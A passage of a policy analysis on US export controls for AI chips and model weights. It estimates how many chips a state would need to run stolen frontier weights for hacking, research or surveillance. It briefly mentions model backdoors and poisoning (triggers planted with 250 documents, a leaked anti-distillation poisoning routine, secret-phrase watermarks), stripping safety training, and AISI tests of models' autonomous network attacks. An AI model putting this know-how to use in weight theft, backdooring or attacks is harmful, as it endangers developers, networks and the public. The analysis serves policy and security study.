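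The security review was the rule's main defence against theft. CSIS counts 19 requirements for large American and allied operators that wanted to build abroad under a general authorisation. They included vetting staff and limiting how fast anyone could read data out of the systems that held model weights. American companies also had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States.

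The rule also required a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had used 10²⁶ operations or more. According to the National Law Review, the count included both pre-training and later training, and BIS would normally approve exports to the allied group and refuse exports elsewhere.

Published weights needed no licence. BIS described this as its general practice, since US export rules do not cover information that anyone can obtain, and it wanted to leave most of the AI trade alone. It cited a 2024 report in which another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, recommended monitoring the risks of published models and keeping the option to restrict them later. But the exemption gave developers a way around the rule, which otherwise covered weights trained anywhere on controlled American chips. As CSIS pointed out, this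 gave countries on a quota a reason to publish.

The licence requirement could not stop theft, because a thief would not apply for a licence. A developer that kept its weights in the United States did not need one, however weak its security. The rule's only protection against theft was its security conditions, which were written for data centres abroad.

Companies never had to meet these requirements. On May 13, 2025, two days before the first compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement had suspended the licensing requirements for both chips and weights, but that the rule remained legally in effect until the department finished the rulemaking needed to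 rescind it.

The decision not to enforce the rule left the older controls on China in place. BIS later drafted a rule that would again have required permits for AI chips worldwide, but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China still links chips to weights by requiring cloud companies that receive the chips to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them.

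### Anthropic's two scenarios and the order of June 2026

Anthropic made a similar case in its May 2026 paper *2028*, though the model leak it worried about was distillation, not stolen weights. It argues that Chinese labs have kept up by evading the chip controls and collecting the outputs of American models. It estimates that if the United States and its allies closed both routes, they might extend their lead from several months to 12 to 24 months.

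In its first scenario for 2028, they have done so. When an American lab releases a much more capable model, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to fix their software and set international rules. In the second scenario, they have left the routes open and sold China more chips. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Chinese state starts using them faster than its rivals do. Huawei and Alibaba also build data centres across poorer countries with Chinese chips, which China can spare because it uses American ones at home.

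Anthropic cites its Mythos model to show why a few months matter. The makers of Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, it could have given its government the same ability to find bugs, which could be used to break into systems.

Anthropic would profit from both policies, because it sells access to the models that Chinese labs imitate and competes with those labs.

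A month after the paper, the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic itself, according to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review. On June 12, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the department sent the company an unpublished letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model. A second letter on June 26 exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 came back on July 1 with extra safeguards, but Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions when the article appeared.

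The order restricted remote access to models whose weights could stay on Anthropic's own computers. BIS had deliberately left such access unrestricted in the Diffusion Rule so that foreign customers could use American models without holding the weights. Restricting it can hinder distillation but does nothing against a thief who already has the weights. The order also caused diplomatic friction. At a G7 lunch that month, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that an American power to "turn off the switch" would hurt the countries building on American AI and the companies selling it.

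### Whether the two barriers multiply

People who want to guard both chips and model weights have to show that each barrier makes the other more effective. If each only added its own delay, a government could strengthen whichever was cheaper and tolerate a leak in the other.

The Diffusion Rule's reasoning does imply multiplication, as long as the aim is to keep a rival from having a model at all. Suppose, purely for illustration, that chip controls have a 90% chance of preventing China from training a frontier model in a given year, and that security has a 90% chance of preventing a theft. If the two are independent, the chance that both hold is

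0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

If chip controls and security against weight theft each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that both held would be 81%, and perfect chip controls would raise it by nine percentage points. If security had only a 10% chance of holding, the combined chance would be 9%, and perfect chip controls would raise it by one point. Most of the government's spending on chip controls would then be wasted, at least for an aim that depends on both.

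The calculation leaves out models that developers publish. If someone publishes an equally good model within the year, China gets the capability even if both barriers hold. The barriers can then delay China only until publication.

If the aim is to limit how much a rival can do with AI, weight theft can make chip controls more valuable. The rival's output is roughly the number of chips it has multiplied by the useful work each chip does. If a stolen model did twice as much useful work per chip as the best Chinese model, withholding 100,000 chips would deny China twice as much work after the theft as before it. This contradicts the claim that a leak in one barrier always lowers the value of the other.

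Neither BIS nor Anthropic measured any of this. Anthropic's estimate of 12 to 24 months assumes both routes are closed, and the company gives no figure for closing only one. It does argue, plausibly, that tighter chip controls would also make distillation harder, because a lab needs a minimum amount of compute to distill effectively. That is some evidence that chips and model access interact, but it has little bearing on stolen weights, which a thief can use without training anything.

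### The case that both barriers leak

The best-known statement of the opposing case is *Whack-a-Chip*, by Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) of the University of California, Berkeley. They argued that hardware controls had "proven unreliable" because Chinese companies were still getting restricted chips and were also learning to do more with the permitted ones. They took most of their evidence from the Chinese internet company Tencent. The rules and chips have changed since the paper came out in late 2024.

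Tencent had just published Hunyuan-Large, a language model that matched or beat other open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, on several tests. According to its documentation, Tencent trained the model on H20s, which Nvidia could then legally sell in China. Gupta and colleagues checked the published training code and found that it used communication software that works only with Nvidia chips, a 16-bit number format that older Nvidia chips lack, and a fast chip-to-chip data transfer method that Nvidia reserves for its data-centre products. The code was consistent with training on H20s, but also with training on other recent data-centre chips.

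They also listed the techniques that had helped Tencent. Its model applied only some of its weights to each token, the shorter number format sped up the calculation, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed software split the model across many chips. Tencent reported using Nvidia's A100, a restricted chip, for a separate image-generation model. That does not prove Tencent evaded the controls, since Chinese companies could buy A100s freely until autumn 2022 and stockpiled them.

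The H20 result is less damaging to the controls than it looks. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but the H20 has only about a sixth by the measure in the export rules. Tencent would have needed many more H20s than H100s for the same work, and the paper does not give the number Tencent used. The comparison was also with other published models, and the leading American models were closed at the time. The efficiency techniques were as much American as Chinese. Google introduced the number format and Microsoft wrote the software, so American labs could get the same gains on a much larger stock of chips.

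Better methods still weaken the controls in one respect. If each year's methods need less compute to reach a given level of ability, a country with a fixed stock of chips will eventually reach it, so the controls can only delay that country.

The evidence of leakage has grown since 2024. Anthropic, which wants stricter controls that close the loopholes, cites government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips, and a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. Gupta and colleagues had instead concluded from similar facts that the United States should train models on limited hardware itself, to track what developers can achieve with it.

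Published models have also spread advanced AI without any theft. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, according to the July article in the National Law Review. On July 16, two weeks after Fable returned, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. K3 beat Fable to the top of a major coding leaderboard. SiliconANGLE reported strong suspicions of large-scale distillation but no evidence that Moonshot had trained K3 on outputs from Mythos. If Chinese labs can match American models within months, stealing a model only gives a state that capability a few months earlier. Those months may still be very valuable when the model can find software vulnerabilities that defenders have not yet fixed.

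### Nvidia's version and the price of chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the controls help China's chipmakers. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure, saying they had given Chinese companies the drive and government support to develop faster. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. In 2026, during the debate over K3, he promoted an open letter, signed by Nvidia, IBM, Microsoft, Meta and others, in favour of published models.

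Nvidia sells the chips that the controls restrict. When the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 in April 2025, the company took a $5.5 billion charge. It also benefits from published models, because anyone who downloads one needs chips to run it. Huang has at least as clear an interest in this debate as Anthropic, on the opposite side.

Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in its chip industry years before the controls, citing the Made in China 2025 plan and the national semiconductor fund. It also cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This does not fully answer Huang, because the controls may have given Chinese chipmakers what state money could not, customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Huawei could gain many such customers and still fall further behind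 Nvidia, whose own output is growing fast.

The prices buyers pay for chips suggest that chips matter more than the sceptics claim. CSIS put the cost of 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips to China. Gupta and colleagues themselves describe Chinese companies stockpiling restricted chips, buying them on illegal markets and renting time on them from cloud companies. A company that could make up the difference with better software would have little reason to go to such lengths. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge".

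The sceptics could answer that companies buy chips mainly to serve customers, and that better software makes each chip more productive and so more worth buying. Both answers are reasonable, but both imply that chips limit how much AI a country can use, even if chips no longer determine whether it can build a good model.

The H200 is a better example for the sceptics, because by April 2026 China had bought none despite the eased licensing policy. Weak demand could explain that, but so could the licence conditions or a decision in Beijing to favour Chinese chips.

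## How many chips it takes to run a stolen model

How much a thief could do with a stolen model depends on how much output each chip can produce when running it. Estimates for closed models have to rely on measurements of published ones. Most public measurements are of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which each have 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active per token. Two larger models came out in 2026. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active, and in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company put the model three to six months behind the leading closed models in reasoning. Mistral Large 4, which the French developer Mistral published on October 29, has about a trillion weights, 52 billion of them active, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

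### The memory floor

A chip runs a model quickly only if the weights sit in its own fast memory. No model of this size fits on one chip, so the operator splits it across several. The smallest number that will do is

chips ≥ (weights × bytes per weight + working memory) ÷ memory per chip.

The KV cache is the working memory where a model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written in a conversation, so it doesn't have to recompute them. Akash Network, a marketplace for rented computing, lists cache sizes from 68.6 to 504 kibibytes per token, depending on the model. V3 is at the bottom of that range because it stores only 576 two-byte numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes (68.6 kibibytes) in total. Ten conversations of 100,000 tokens each therefore take about 70 gigabytes.

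At one byte per weight, V3 therefore needs at least ten 80-gigabyte H100s, since (671 + 70) ÷ 80 = 9.3. The table gives the same calculation for other chips and models, always with 70 gigabytes of working memory. The GB300 belongs to one of the two generations that make up most of Nvidia's 2026 output, and the Ascend 950DT is the Huawei chip best suited to writing answers. The last row uses a guessed size for a very large closed model.

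| Model and storage | Memory needed | H100 (80 GB) | H200 (141 GB) | GB300 (288 GB) | Ascend 950DT (144 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, one byte per weight | 741 GB | 10 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3, half a byte per weight | 406 GB | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 4, one byte per weight | 1,070 GB | 14 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Hypothetical five-terabyte model | 5,070 GB | 64 | 36 | 18 | 36 |

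Real installations come close to these numbers. The vLLM developers (2026), who make a free program for running models, fitted DeepSeek's V3.2 onto two GB300s at half a byte per weight. At one byte per weight they needed four, because such software usually splits a model across two, four or eight chips. Mistral's published examples all use eight chips.

The minimum number of chips depends on the assumptions. At the top of Akash's range, the same ten conversations would need 516 gigabytes, and V3 would take 15 H100s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to build many of its 2026 950DTs with only 96 gigabytes, which would raise V3's minimum on that chip from six chips to eight. Developers are also storing weights more compactly. V4-Pro has more than twice as many weights as V3, but DeepSeek stores most of them in half a byte each, so the file is only somewhat over 800 gigabytes.

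These hardware requirements would not stop a state. At the $25,000 per H100 that CSIS used, the chips needed for even the five-terabyte model would cost only $1.6 million. If the controls hold a thief back, they do so by limiting how much work the chips can do once the model is running.

### Why writing is slower than reading

A model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it reads the input. All the input tokens are available from the start, so the chip can load a set of weights once and apply it to thousands of tokens before loading the next. Prefill speed is therefore limited by how fast the chip does arithmetic. In decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For a single user, the chip must fetch all the active weights from memory for every token.

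The cloud company Verda gives the H100's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it moves data between memory and processor, as 3.35 terabytes per second. V3's active weights take up about 37 gigabytes, so fetching them limits output to

3,350 ÷ 37 ≈ 90 tokens per second per chip.

The same chip can do nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, enough for about 27,000 tokens per second at V3's 74 billion operations per token. With one user, more than 99% of that capacity goes unused while the chip waits for memory.

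Operators get around this by serving many users at once. The chip reads the weights once and uses them for the next token of every conversation in the batch. It still has to read each conversation's working memory separately, but that is much less data. In DeepSeek's service, the working memory for each output token covered 4,989 tokens on average, or about 0.35 gigabytes, compared with 37 gigabytes of weights.

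V3 needs especially large batches. Most of its layers contain 256 blocks called experts, and each token uses only eight per layer. Different tokens go to different experts, so a small batch leaves most experts with few tokens to process. DeepSeek addresses this by spreading the experts over 32 chips for prefill and 144 for decode, according to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025). A thief with ten chips could run V3 but could not copy that arrangement.

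Large batches also slow down each reply. Nvidia's *How to get best performance on DeepSeek-R1 in TensorRT-LLM* reports that eight Blackwell chips produce either over 250 tokens per second for each user or over 30,000 per second in total. *InferenceX Articles*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a configuration in which speeding up replies from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut each chip's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

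Huawei's chips also produce more text in total when each user receives it more slowly. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, ran R1 on the Ascend 910 and got 1,943 tokens per second per chip when each user received about 20 per second. At 67 per second per user, output fell to 538 per chip, because each chip could handle only 8 conversations at a time instead of 96. A state that can tolerate slow replies will get several times more output from its chips than a company whose customers need fast ones.

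### Tokens per chip

On the day in February 2025 that DeepSeek reported, its H800s wrote an average of

168 billion ÷ 1,814 ≈ 93 million output tokens per chip per day,

or about 1,070 per second. That average includes the chips that were busy reading. An eight-chip machine could read 73,700 tokens per second or write 14,800, which implies that about 95 machines were reading and 131 writing. Each chip in the writing machines produced 1,850 tokens per second.

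DeepSeek had favourable conditions. It had already processed 56% of the input in earlier requests and stored the results, so its chips processed only about 1.6 new input tokens for every token they generated. It generated replies at 20 to 22 tokens per second. At night, when demand fell, DeepSeek moved machines to research, so few stood idle.

Other engineers have matched these rates with published software. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second per eight-chip machine, or nearly 2,800 per chip, using 96 H100s and inputs of 2,000 tokens. A second Huawei paper, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), reports 2,400 per chip on the Ascend 910C. These figures cover only decode, and Huawei has an interest in reporting good results for its own chips. Still, a thief with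 about a hundred chips would not need DeepSeek's private software to come close to DeepSeek's efficiency.

SemiAnalysis runs an ongoing benchmark under harder conditions than DeepSeek's. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, with no earlier turns to reuse, so the chips process five times as much new text per output token as DeepSeek's did. SemiAnalysis published the R1 results in *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, from runs in February 2026, and in companion pages for the H200 and B300. Each figure counts input and output tokens together, so output is about a ninth of the total.

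| Chip | Tokens per second per chip, at 50 per second per user | Of which output | Highest measured | Of which output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 74 | 8 | 1,376 | 153 |
| H200 | 982 | 109 | 2,965 | 329 |
| B300 | 1,779 | 198 | 15,868 | 1,763 |

The H100's result at 50 tokens per second is strikingly low, probably because of its limited memory. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, slightly less than V3's weights, so the operator has to split the model across machines with slower links between them. Eight H200s hold the whole model with room to spare, and each produces 13 times as much as an H100, although the two chips do arithmetic at the same speed.

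Most of this spread falls between about 100 and 1,000 output tokens per second for each H100-equivalent, a unit that measures a stock of chips by its rated speed. An operator as skilled as DeepSeek, with users who can wait and plenty of stored input, gets about 1,000. An operator who wants quick replies to long new inputs gets about 100, roughly the H200's result.

The figure of 100 is also a rough estimate for a much larger model. If a five-terabyte model used the same share of its weights for each token as V3, it would use about 275 billion weights per token, and each token would take seven or eight times as much computation as it does with V3.

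### From tokens to copies

A copy here means one conversation or task that the model works on continuously at 20 tokens (about 15 English words) per second, or 1.7 million tokens a day. An H100 that generates 1,000 tokens per second can run 50 copies. If each answer takes 1,000 tokens, those copies produce 86,400 answers a day.

Longer reasoning means fewer answers, and on V3's design it also means fewer copies can run at once. Suppose each answer takes 100,000 tokens. Halfway through an answer, the model holds 50,000 tokens in working memory, which take up 3.5 gigabytes. If half of an H100's memory is free for this, the chip has room for about 11 copies instead of 50. Rounding down to ten copies gives 200 tokens per second, or about 170 answers per day.

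Ord's rule that 100 times more thinking allows one hundredth as many tasks would have given 864 tasks. Working memory limits reduce that number by another factor of five, though newer models may avoid most of this loss. V4-Pro needs a tenth as much working memory as V3.2 for a million-token conversation.

H100-equivalents are a poor measure of decode capacity, which depends more on memory bandwidth than on rated speed. Epoch AI lists the Ascend 950DT at about half the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers but with 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, slightly more than the H100. A hundred H100-equivalents of 950DTs would be about 200 chips, with more than twice the total bandwidth of 100 H100s.

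Measurements on the older Ascend support the same conclusion. Zuo and colleagues got 1.29 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second of rated speed, compared with 0.93 in DeepSeek's live service and 1.17 in DeepSeek's best published test. But Epoch AI cautions that Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so Huawei's chips probably fall short of their ratings in ordinary use.

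The advantage applies only to chips with high-bandwidth memory. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues judged in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that slower memory is unsuitable for running models on a large scale. Huawei's cheaper 950PR, which has 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, is designed for prefill, where bandwidth matters less.

### Falling prices and a fixed file

Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, though the rate varies widely with the measure. Earlier, in March 2025, it found that the price of matching a fixed test score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test. Researchers in MIT's FutureTech group also estimated a factor of five to ten in late 2025. They attributed about a threefold yearly gain to better methods, after excluding the effects of cheaper chips and competition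 between sellers.

Better software lets a thief get more output from the same chips, even if the stolen weights never change. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked V4-Pro for six weeks after its April 2026 release. On Nvidia's B200, software changes alone raised output at a fixed reply speed by about 1.7 times. On the B300, output tripled in under a week. On AMD's MI355X, it rose more than a hundredfold in 26 days, but the chip had started at one or two tokens per second per user, which made it practically useless. Most of these gains came from making a new design work properly, and an operator can get them only once.

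A thief might take longer to get a stolen model running efficiently. Engineers at several companies were able to tune V4-Pro in public because DeepSeek had published it. Even then, Nvidia's own software had a fixed setting that did not match V4-Pro's size. The software ran without crashing but produced invalid text for more than a week, until SemiAnalysis found the fault. A thief running a secret design could not ask outsiders for help with an error like that. If the model's developer had run it on Google's or Amazon's chips, the thief would also have to rewrite much of the software.

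Storing the weights in fewer bits also helps, but it too is a one-time gain. Using half a byte per weight roughly halves the minimum memory needed, as with V3.2 on two GB300s. DeepSeek trained V4 to tolerate this lower precision, and a stolen model without such training might lose some accuracy.

Newer chips produce much more output from the same model weights. In SemiAnalysis' benchmark, a B300's highest output on R1 is more than five times an H200's, and about three times as much per dollar of rental. But the January 2026 policy allows sales to China only up to H200-class chips.

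The largest reductions in computation come from new models, so a stolen copy of an older model doesn't benefit from them. In DeepSeek's internal tests, reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the new base model matches V4-Pro's with 8 to 16 billion active weights instead of 49 billion, which cuts the computation per token by a factor of three to six. The new model came out about five months after V4-Pro.

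With the same chips and the same stolen file, a thief might double or triple the number of copies it can run, mostly in the first few months. After that, the number would stay roughly constant unless the thief bought more chips. A developer that kept training new models could run several times more copies of equal ability each year than the year before.

### Copies per stock of chips

The table applies these rates to three sizes of chip stock, all of which at least some governments or companies could obtain. The higher figure in each range assumes DeepSeek's efficiency on a model like V3. The lower figure assumes a tenth of that output, to allow for a much larger model, more input to process or weaker software. A short answer is 1,000 tokens and a long one is 100,000. A hundred H100s have 8 terabytes of memory, so even the smallest stock could hold the hypothetical five-terabyte model.

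| H100-equivalents | Copies at once, short answers | Short answers per day | Copies at once, long reasoning | Long answers per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 to 5,000 | 0.9 to 9 million | 100 to 1,000 | 1,700 to 17,000 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 to 500,000 | 90 to 900 million | 10,000 to 100,000 | 170,000 to 1.7 million |
| 1 million | 5 to 50 million | 9 to 90 billion | 1 to 10 million | 17 to 170 million |

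## Which uses need few chips and which need many

A hundred H100s can run at least a hundred copies of a stolen frontier model at once. That would be plenty to break into a few foreign networks, but a national chatbot would need hundreds of thousands of chips. The table ranks some possible uses by the number of H100-equivalents they would occupy. Most rows assume 100 to 1,000 output tokens per second from each H100-equivalent. Where only a dollar cost is public, the conversion assumes an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour.

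| Use | Assumed workload | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the model | Enough memory to load it | 10 to 64 |
| Cyber operations | 1,000 attempts a month at a simulated network attack | 40 to 400 |
| Hard research problems | 68 open mathematics problems, with repeated attempts, in a month | 120 |
| AI research | 30,000 agents running at once | 3,000 to 30,000 |
| Mass surveillance | Reading 7,500 words a day from each of a billion people | 30,000 to 300,000 |
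| Public chatbot, short answers | Ten answers a day for each of 1.2 billion people | 140,000 to 1.4 million |
| Public chatbot, long reasoning | One answer a day for each of 1.2 billion people | 7 to 70 million |

### Cyber operations

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

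If a model wrote all 100 million tokens as output, one attempt would occupy an H100 for between 28 hours and 12 days. The real figure is probably much lower, because an agent spends most of its tokens rereading its own earlier work, which takes less computing than writing. AISI's costs also suggest a lower figure. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 per run, and a maximum below $60, on narrower hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens. At $2.50 an hour, $10 would rent one H100 for four hours and $60 would rent it for a day.

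Even on the more cautious estimate, 400 chips could make a thousand attempts a month. At the first version's success rate, about 300 would succeed, roughly what 40 specialists could do working full time. Real networks would be harder to attack than the simulation, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

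Longer operations need more computing power. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the tokens an agent needs for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take to do it. A task that would take that person an hour uses millions of tokens, and a week's work uses billions. A hundred H100s can generate 26 to 260 billion tokens a month, enough for about 5 to 50 week-long operations if each used five billion.

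### Why China's motive has changed

Lohn told the congressional commission that China had few reasons to steal AI until recently. In his account, American companies are racing to build the most capable systems, while China is racing to get its models widely used. Chinese developers give away models that are cheap to build and good enough for many jobs, which they can do without stealing from frontier developers.

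He thinks cyber capability is changing this, because the leading models now offer a tactical advantage. In 2025, a system from the company XBow topped a ranking of people who find software flaws for rewards. Companies with such systems also hold lists of thousands of unfixed flaws. A thief could use a stolen list without running the model.

Lohn also gives reasons why Beijing might not want a foreign model in general use. Beijing worries that a foreign supplier could cut off access in a crisis, and that developers can build their own views or hidden triggers into a model. American researchers have planted such triggers with just 250 documents, and code that leaked from Anthropic in 2026 included a routine for poisoning models that try to copy its product. A small team of specialists could closely monitor a stolen model for traps, but a government could hardly do so once the model was in every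 office and phone.

Studying the stolen model takes the fewest chips, but it may teach the thief less than one might expect. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and by his own account hasty list of motives, that the weights reveal a model's architecture but little about how its developer trained it. He makes an exception for models trained on the developer's internal documents, because the thief could get research secrets by asking the model for them.

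### Hard research problems

Weapons laboratories do not publish what it costs to solve their problems with AI, but some costs are public for mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought most significant and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof that a computer program could check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none.

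Epoch AI then gave Astra larger budgets and more attempts, which raised its total to five problems solved. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384. The failures cost far more, bringing the total for all attempts to over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. The full $220,000 would rent about 120 H100s for a month at $2.50 an hour each. The attempts probably used fewer chips than that, since Epoch AI counted costs at commercial prices, which include the seller's profit.

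These results are already out of date. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of the solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

A state with few chips can concentrate them on a few questions. Ord points out that an operator can use 1,000 times the usual compute on a deep mathematics problem and the normal amount on everything else. Extra compute eventually stops helping, though. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, found that gains leveled off in every period it examined. AISI found that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, as in programming and mathematics. On a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual compute budget.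 Weapons research that depends on physical experiments would probably gain less from extra compute than mathematics did.

### AI research by agents

Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An H100 can run about one to ten copies of a model during long tasks, so 30,000 agents would need 3,000 to 30,000 H100-equivalents. The same article reports more than a billion agent decisions that month. If they all came from this platform, each agent made one about every 80 seconds. Agents that spend much of that time waiting for programs to finish would need fewer chips, but Anthropic's models are probably larger than DeepSeek's, which would raise the number. The estimate excludes the chips needed for the experiments that the agents design.

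A single research project can need few chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as gentic.news summarises it, describes an AI safety project in which Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents' work cost about $18,000, enough to rent ten H100s for a month. A state with 300 chips could therefore run about 30 such projects a month, but it could not match Anthropic's whole research operation.

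Banerjee sees real value in stealing a model before its release if it can speed up AI research. He writes that a country that was behind could overtake its rivals if the model made research five times faster. He is less sure that an unreleased model would be worth stealing otherwise.

### Serving, watching and selling

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). If each asked ten questions a day and got answers of about 1,000 tokens, ChatGPT would generate 12 trillion tokens a day, which would take 140,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. At this scale, long reasoning would be out of reach for any state, since one answer of 100,000 tokens per person per day would take at least 7 million H100-equivalents with a model of V3's design.

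Serving OpenAI's business customers alone takes many chips. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI said that its APIs, through which other companies' software uses its models, processed more than 15 billion tokens a minute. At the rate of DeepSeek's service, which read and wrote about 5,000 tokens per second per chip, this traffic would need about 50,000 H100-equivalents. At the H200's rate in SemiAnalysis' benchmark, with quick replies to long new inputs, it would need about 250,000. Neither estimate includes ChatGPT's users.

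Banerjee lists mass surveillance among the uses open to a thief who strips out a model's safety training. Surveillance is mostly reading, and one of DeepSeek's chips could read roughly 4,000 new tokens per second, or 350 million a day. Reading 7,500 words (10,000 tokens) a day from each of a billion people would therefore take about 30,000 chips, or perhaps ten times as many with a much larger model. A government could sharply reduce the number of chips needed by having a small model read everything and pass one message in a hundred to the stolen model. China already has suitable small models, so a theft would add little to its surveillance capability.

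Selling access abroad looks like a poor reason to steal weights. Banerjee argues that a country such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. If the thief offered a model that was not yet on the market, the developer could release its own best model at a lower price. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them in May 2026. This weakens Banerjee's case a little, because even an expensive seller can find customers in a shortage, but that seller would still need a great many chips.

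Selling the stolen weights takes no chips. Banerjee thinks another state might pay $100 million or more for them, though he doubts the price would hold if free models were only months behind the stolen one. Epoch AI put that gap at four months. Banerjee also thinks a state is unlikely to publish stolen weights or offer the model to the public, because the developer could recognise its own model, for example by having trained it to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase.

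### Limiting volume and denying a use

If the aim of chip controls is to restrict how much AI China's economy can use, they can keep working after a theft of model weights. A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents could not give a billion people ten answers a day from a model of DeepSeek's size, let alone a larger one, and stealing better weights would not change that.

Export controls are much less effective at preventing a single dangerous use. A hundred H100s cost about $2.5 million, a thousandth of the value of the servers in the alleged Supermicro smuggling scheme, and export rules probably can't stop a determined state from getting that many. The original military reason for controlling even small quantities of chips is therefore much weaker once a state has the weights.

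Stolen weights can greatly reduce the number of chips an operation needs. MIRI found that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to match the better-trained one. An operation that takes 100 chips with stolen weights might therefore take 2,500 with a domestic model trained with a tenth of the compute, assuming that extra inference still improves its results. The weights matter most to a state with few chips, and the motives for theft that Lohn and Banerjee find most convincing mostly involve uses that need few chips or a moderate number.

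### Does quantity matter in cyber operations?

However, success in hacking may also depend on which side uses more compute. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who argued from AISI's results that defenders must use more tokens to find flaws in a system than attackers will. If so, the side with more chips would have an advantage, and the controls would help protect American networks.

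AISI's tests support part of this. No model finished the network simulation with a budget below 30 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million. AISI found that the success rate rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five percentage points per doubling. At that rate, an attacker who could use only a tenth as many tokens on a target would have a success rate nearly 20 percentage points lower.

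But a state with a hundred chips could still use as much computing power on each target as a state with more, since one attempt at AISI's simulation would use all of them for less than three hours. The shortage would limit how many targets it could attack at once. Thousands of week-long operations a month would take around 10,000 chips or more, which a government might prefer to use elsewhere. The controls may therefore protect lower-priority targets, such as the thousandth most important, while doing little for the top ten.

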